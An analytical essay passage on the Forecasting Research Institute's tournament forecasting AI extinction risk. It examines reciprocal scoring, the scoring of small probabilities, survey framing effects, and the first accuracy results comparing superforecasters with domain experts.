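Nobody will know before 2100 whether 3% or 0.38% was the better forecast of extinction from AI, and a single outcome will not settle it even then. A small bonus due in 2100 would have motivated nobody, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. FRI therefore put grant money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on accuracy on questions due by those dates, as Karger explained in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. It also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. For years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring.

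The early questions had a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, as Witkowski (2021) explains in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is one such rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²), but 0.196 for saying 1%.

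Now suppose the same forecaster has to predict the superforecasters' median, expects it to be 1%, and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from it. The expected penalty is about zero for predicting 1% and 0.036 (0.19²) for predicting 20%. The payment therefore rewards knowledge of the superforecasters' opinions, and the forecaster earns most by predicting 1%, whatever happens to humanity.

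In the XPT, this forecaster did not have to hide the 20%. FRI asked participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. It paid only for the predictions, but the published results mostly use people's own forecasts. FRI's overview of the AI forecasts, written with Rose Hadshar, still calls them incentivised, which is true only indirectly, in that the prospect of payment may have encouraged people to study the subject. This somewhat weakens Alexander's worry about deferring to forecasters paid for accuracy, since nobody was paid for the accuracy of the extinction forecasts that troubled him.

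### The case for reciprocal scoring

Three months before the tournament, the organisers set out their reasons in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters. The paper called scoring against real outcomes the "gold standard" and scoring against other people's forecasts a "silver standard". It proposed pairing every distant question with one about what others would predict, so that participants would get feedback within days instead of decades. It also said researchers should treat the silver standard warily, and trust it only where it reduced noise or bias or helped to predict real outcomes.

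The theory comes from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and everyone expects that work to lead to the same answer, Bob and Charlie's best choice is to do it too.

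The XPT did not meet the second condition, because its experts and superforecasters still reached different answers after working on the questions for months. The first condition was also doubtful in the teams where effort faded.

A more formal version of the theory has the same weakness. In this model, forecasters want to be close to both the truth and the average forecast, so their best answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. If everyone's information is unbiased, each person's best guess about the others equals their own estimate, and they report it honestly. But if a forecaster believes 20% and expects others to say 1%, the best answer with equal weights is 10.5%, and it moves towards 1% as the prize grows.

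Karger and colleagues acknowledged that people might adjust their answers if they thought their peers were biased, but argued that nobody would expect bias from forecasters with strong records. That is plausible for elections and oil prices. However, many people who worried about AI thought the superforecasters were wrong about it.

The paper also discusses private information, which a forecaster should ignore if the other team is unlikely to have it. It proposes large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams would not have helped the XPT's biology expert, who could not share dangerous details. Anyone with such evidence would have predicted the superforecasters' median more accurately by ignoring it.

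The main evidence for the method is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group $100 prizes for the best Brier scores and another group the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win only by lottery.

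On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). The two groups spent about the same time on the survey and consulted about as many sources.

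Reciprocal scoring can make people try harder and forecast better. But the superforecasters on the panel were offered a prize for predicting the real outcomes, which tied their forecasts, the scoring target, to the truth. In the XPT, participants had to predict the opinions of people who were not paid for accuracy and would get no feedback from real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, calls the results very promising but notes that the set-up was closer to a different method, in which a proxy stands in for the true answer. It leaves open whether reciprocal scoring would work as well elsewhere.

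The experiment shows that people respond to the incentive by doing research, so critics would go a little too far if they said that success on questions with known answers proves nothing about questions without them. But the experiment cannot show that research on extinction leads towards the truth. Forecasters of next month's temperature can all consult the same records, and careful ones will end up near the right answer and near each other. For extinction from AI, agreement might come from shared evidence or from a shared mistake, and no experiment can establish which without an outcome.

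A second study in the same paper illustrates the difficulty. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many American deaths various Covid-19 policies would prevent, and their answers were similar. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander compared their answers with the best scientific paper he knew and thought they ranked the policies roughly right. But he said this would not impress him much, because the forecasters might have found the same paper and repeated its results.

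The forecaster Nuño Sempere made the basic objection in *Better scoring rules* (2022), two months before the XPT began. He compared reciprocal scoring to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick. Under such a rule, he argued, forecasters try to predict what will be mainstream among forecasters. Karger answered in the interview that this depends on whose opinion they must predict. Someone predicting a random New Yorker's view on a difficult question might just say 50%, but predicting the views of a group with a good record requires thought about the subject. This answer holds only to the extent that the group's record is relevant.

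### Why small probabilities are hard to score

Even a large set of extinction-like questions with known outcomes would be a poor test if FRI scored it with the usual Brier score, which barely penalizes large relative errors about small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 3% chance. Someone who says 0.38% can expect a Brier score only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, worse than someone who says 3%. Someone who says 47.4% when the true chance is 50% can expect about the same penalty, although that mistake is trivial and the first understates a danger by a factor of eight.

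A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, penalises the first error about 26 times as heavily as the second. But it can favour the more accurate forecaster only if some of the events happen. If 20 independent events each have a true chance of 3%, the chance that none occurs is 54%. In that case, someone who said 0.38% every time scores better under either rule than someone who said 3%.

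The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with less extreme probabilities. Karger said most evidence about forecasting comes from events with true probabilities between 20% and 80%. The 2022 technical report called for scoring rules that reward fine distinctions among tiny probabilities, and for practice at judging chances below 1%. Two years later, Karger admitted that the XPT had "largely papered over" the problem of how to ask for such forecasts.

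A survey of the public suggests that estimates of small risks could depend enormously on how the question is asked. Several hundred people first gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures. FRI then asked for odds instead of percentages and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times smaller than the original 2%.

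The lower numbers are not reliable evidence of people's true beliefs. When FRI removed the smallest of the reference probabilities in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express it. The survey also changed two things at once, so the odds format may not explain the whole effect.

In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on XPT participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still matter. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' estimates of extinction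 from AI by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the superforecasters would have said about 1 in 260,000 and the experts about 1 in 330,000, and the gap between them would have almost disappeared.

The XPT's forecasts give the employee some support. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, and both groups put extinction from natural causes by 2100 at about 0.004%, so both were evidently willing to use very small numbers. But the direct test is to repeat the survey with experts and superforecasters, which FRI had not done by September 2024.

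### The first accuracy results

Readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted that the superforecasters' short-run record was much evidence of their skill at forecasting 2100, and one recalled that Tetlock himself had been very sceptical of predictions more than a few years ahead. Another asked what forecasters in 1935 would have said about the chance that someone would build and use an atomic bomb within ten years. That example seems stronger in hindsight than it is, because many other feared inventions never arrived.

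The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped to learn whether forecasters' accuracy was related to how worried they were. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI's summary of its September 2025 accuracy study, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The full list had 172, presumably because FRI counted each date as a separate question.

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

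Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the assumption of no change, but they did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Such questions favour people who expect little to happen and are a poor guide to who would notice an approaching catastrophe.

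Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI actually achieved on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
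| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, the result that both groups had thought least likely of the four.

The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters about AI. But the four AI results all depended on rapid progress in the same technology, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both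 fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasters' short-run accuracy therefore supports neither the low risk estimates nor greater concern about AI.

Zero correlation in these data does not prove that skill is irrelevant to long-run judgement. Thirty-eight questions measure individual skill imprecisely, especially as most participants answered only some of them, and imprecise measurement pushes a correlation towards zero. The most and least worried participants had also made similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes could reveal little difference in accuracy between them. Karger had predicted a "muddled" result for this reason a year earlier, saying that it is hard to tell at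 the start of a curve whether it will stay flat or grow exponentially.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models made worse forecasts when a quantity was growing at an accelerating rate and its behaviour might suddenly change. This is only a hint that general forecasting skill can be a handicap on such questions, because language models may not fail for the same reasons as people.

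The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. It covers global temperature, spending on computer research, employment in rich countries, deadly health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. Another question is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no, which both groups thought far more likely, would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91). A no would therefore provide very little evidence about which group was more accurate.

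### Confirmation and the distant future

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues explain the failure to agree by the same bias they suspected in strong believers in AI risk. They write that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners who revised their probabilities to fit the evidence, but is less puzzling if people mostly look for support for their own views when no result that could embarrass them is expected soon.

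The believers' forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. This may be reasonable, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is much more capable should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The believers also overestimated how concerned other people were, which is harder to excuse because they had months of discussion in which to learn what others thought. Still, they could have misjudged opinion and been right about AI. Sceptics could equally have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they had no more reason than believers to fear embarrassment in 2100.

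FRI had reported a related pattern in 2023. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, which FRI called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that fifth was only five people.

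Hadshar and FRI argued that these lower estimates deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting opinion are also more accurate in general. They noted some evidence of such a link for short-range questions and none for long-range ones. They also cautioned that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

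The second finding adds little to the first. If the people most worried about AI overestimate everyone else's forecasts, they will score badly at predicting opinion, and the high scorers will be less worried. This would happen even if nobody knew anything about extinction. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and because most participants gave low estimates, that assumption would have led sceptics to score better than worried participants.

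The 2025 accuracy results further weaken the case for the lower estimates, because they showed no tendency for more accurate forecasters to give lower numbers. The journal article acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events. Those limits apply to the experts' 3% as much as to the superforecasters' 0.38%.
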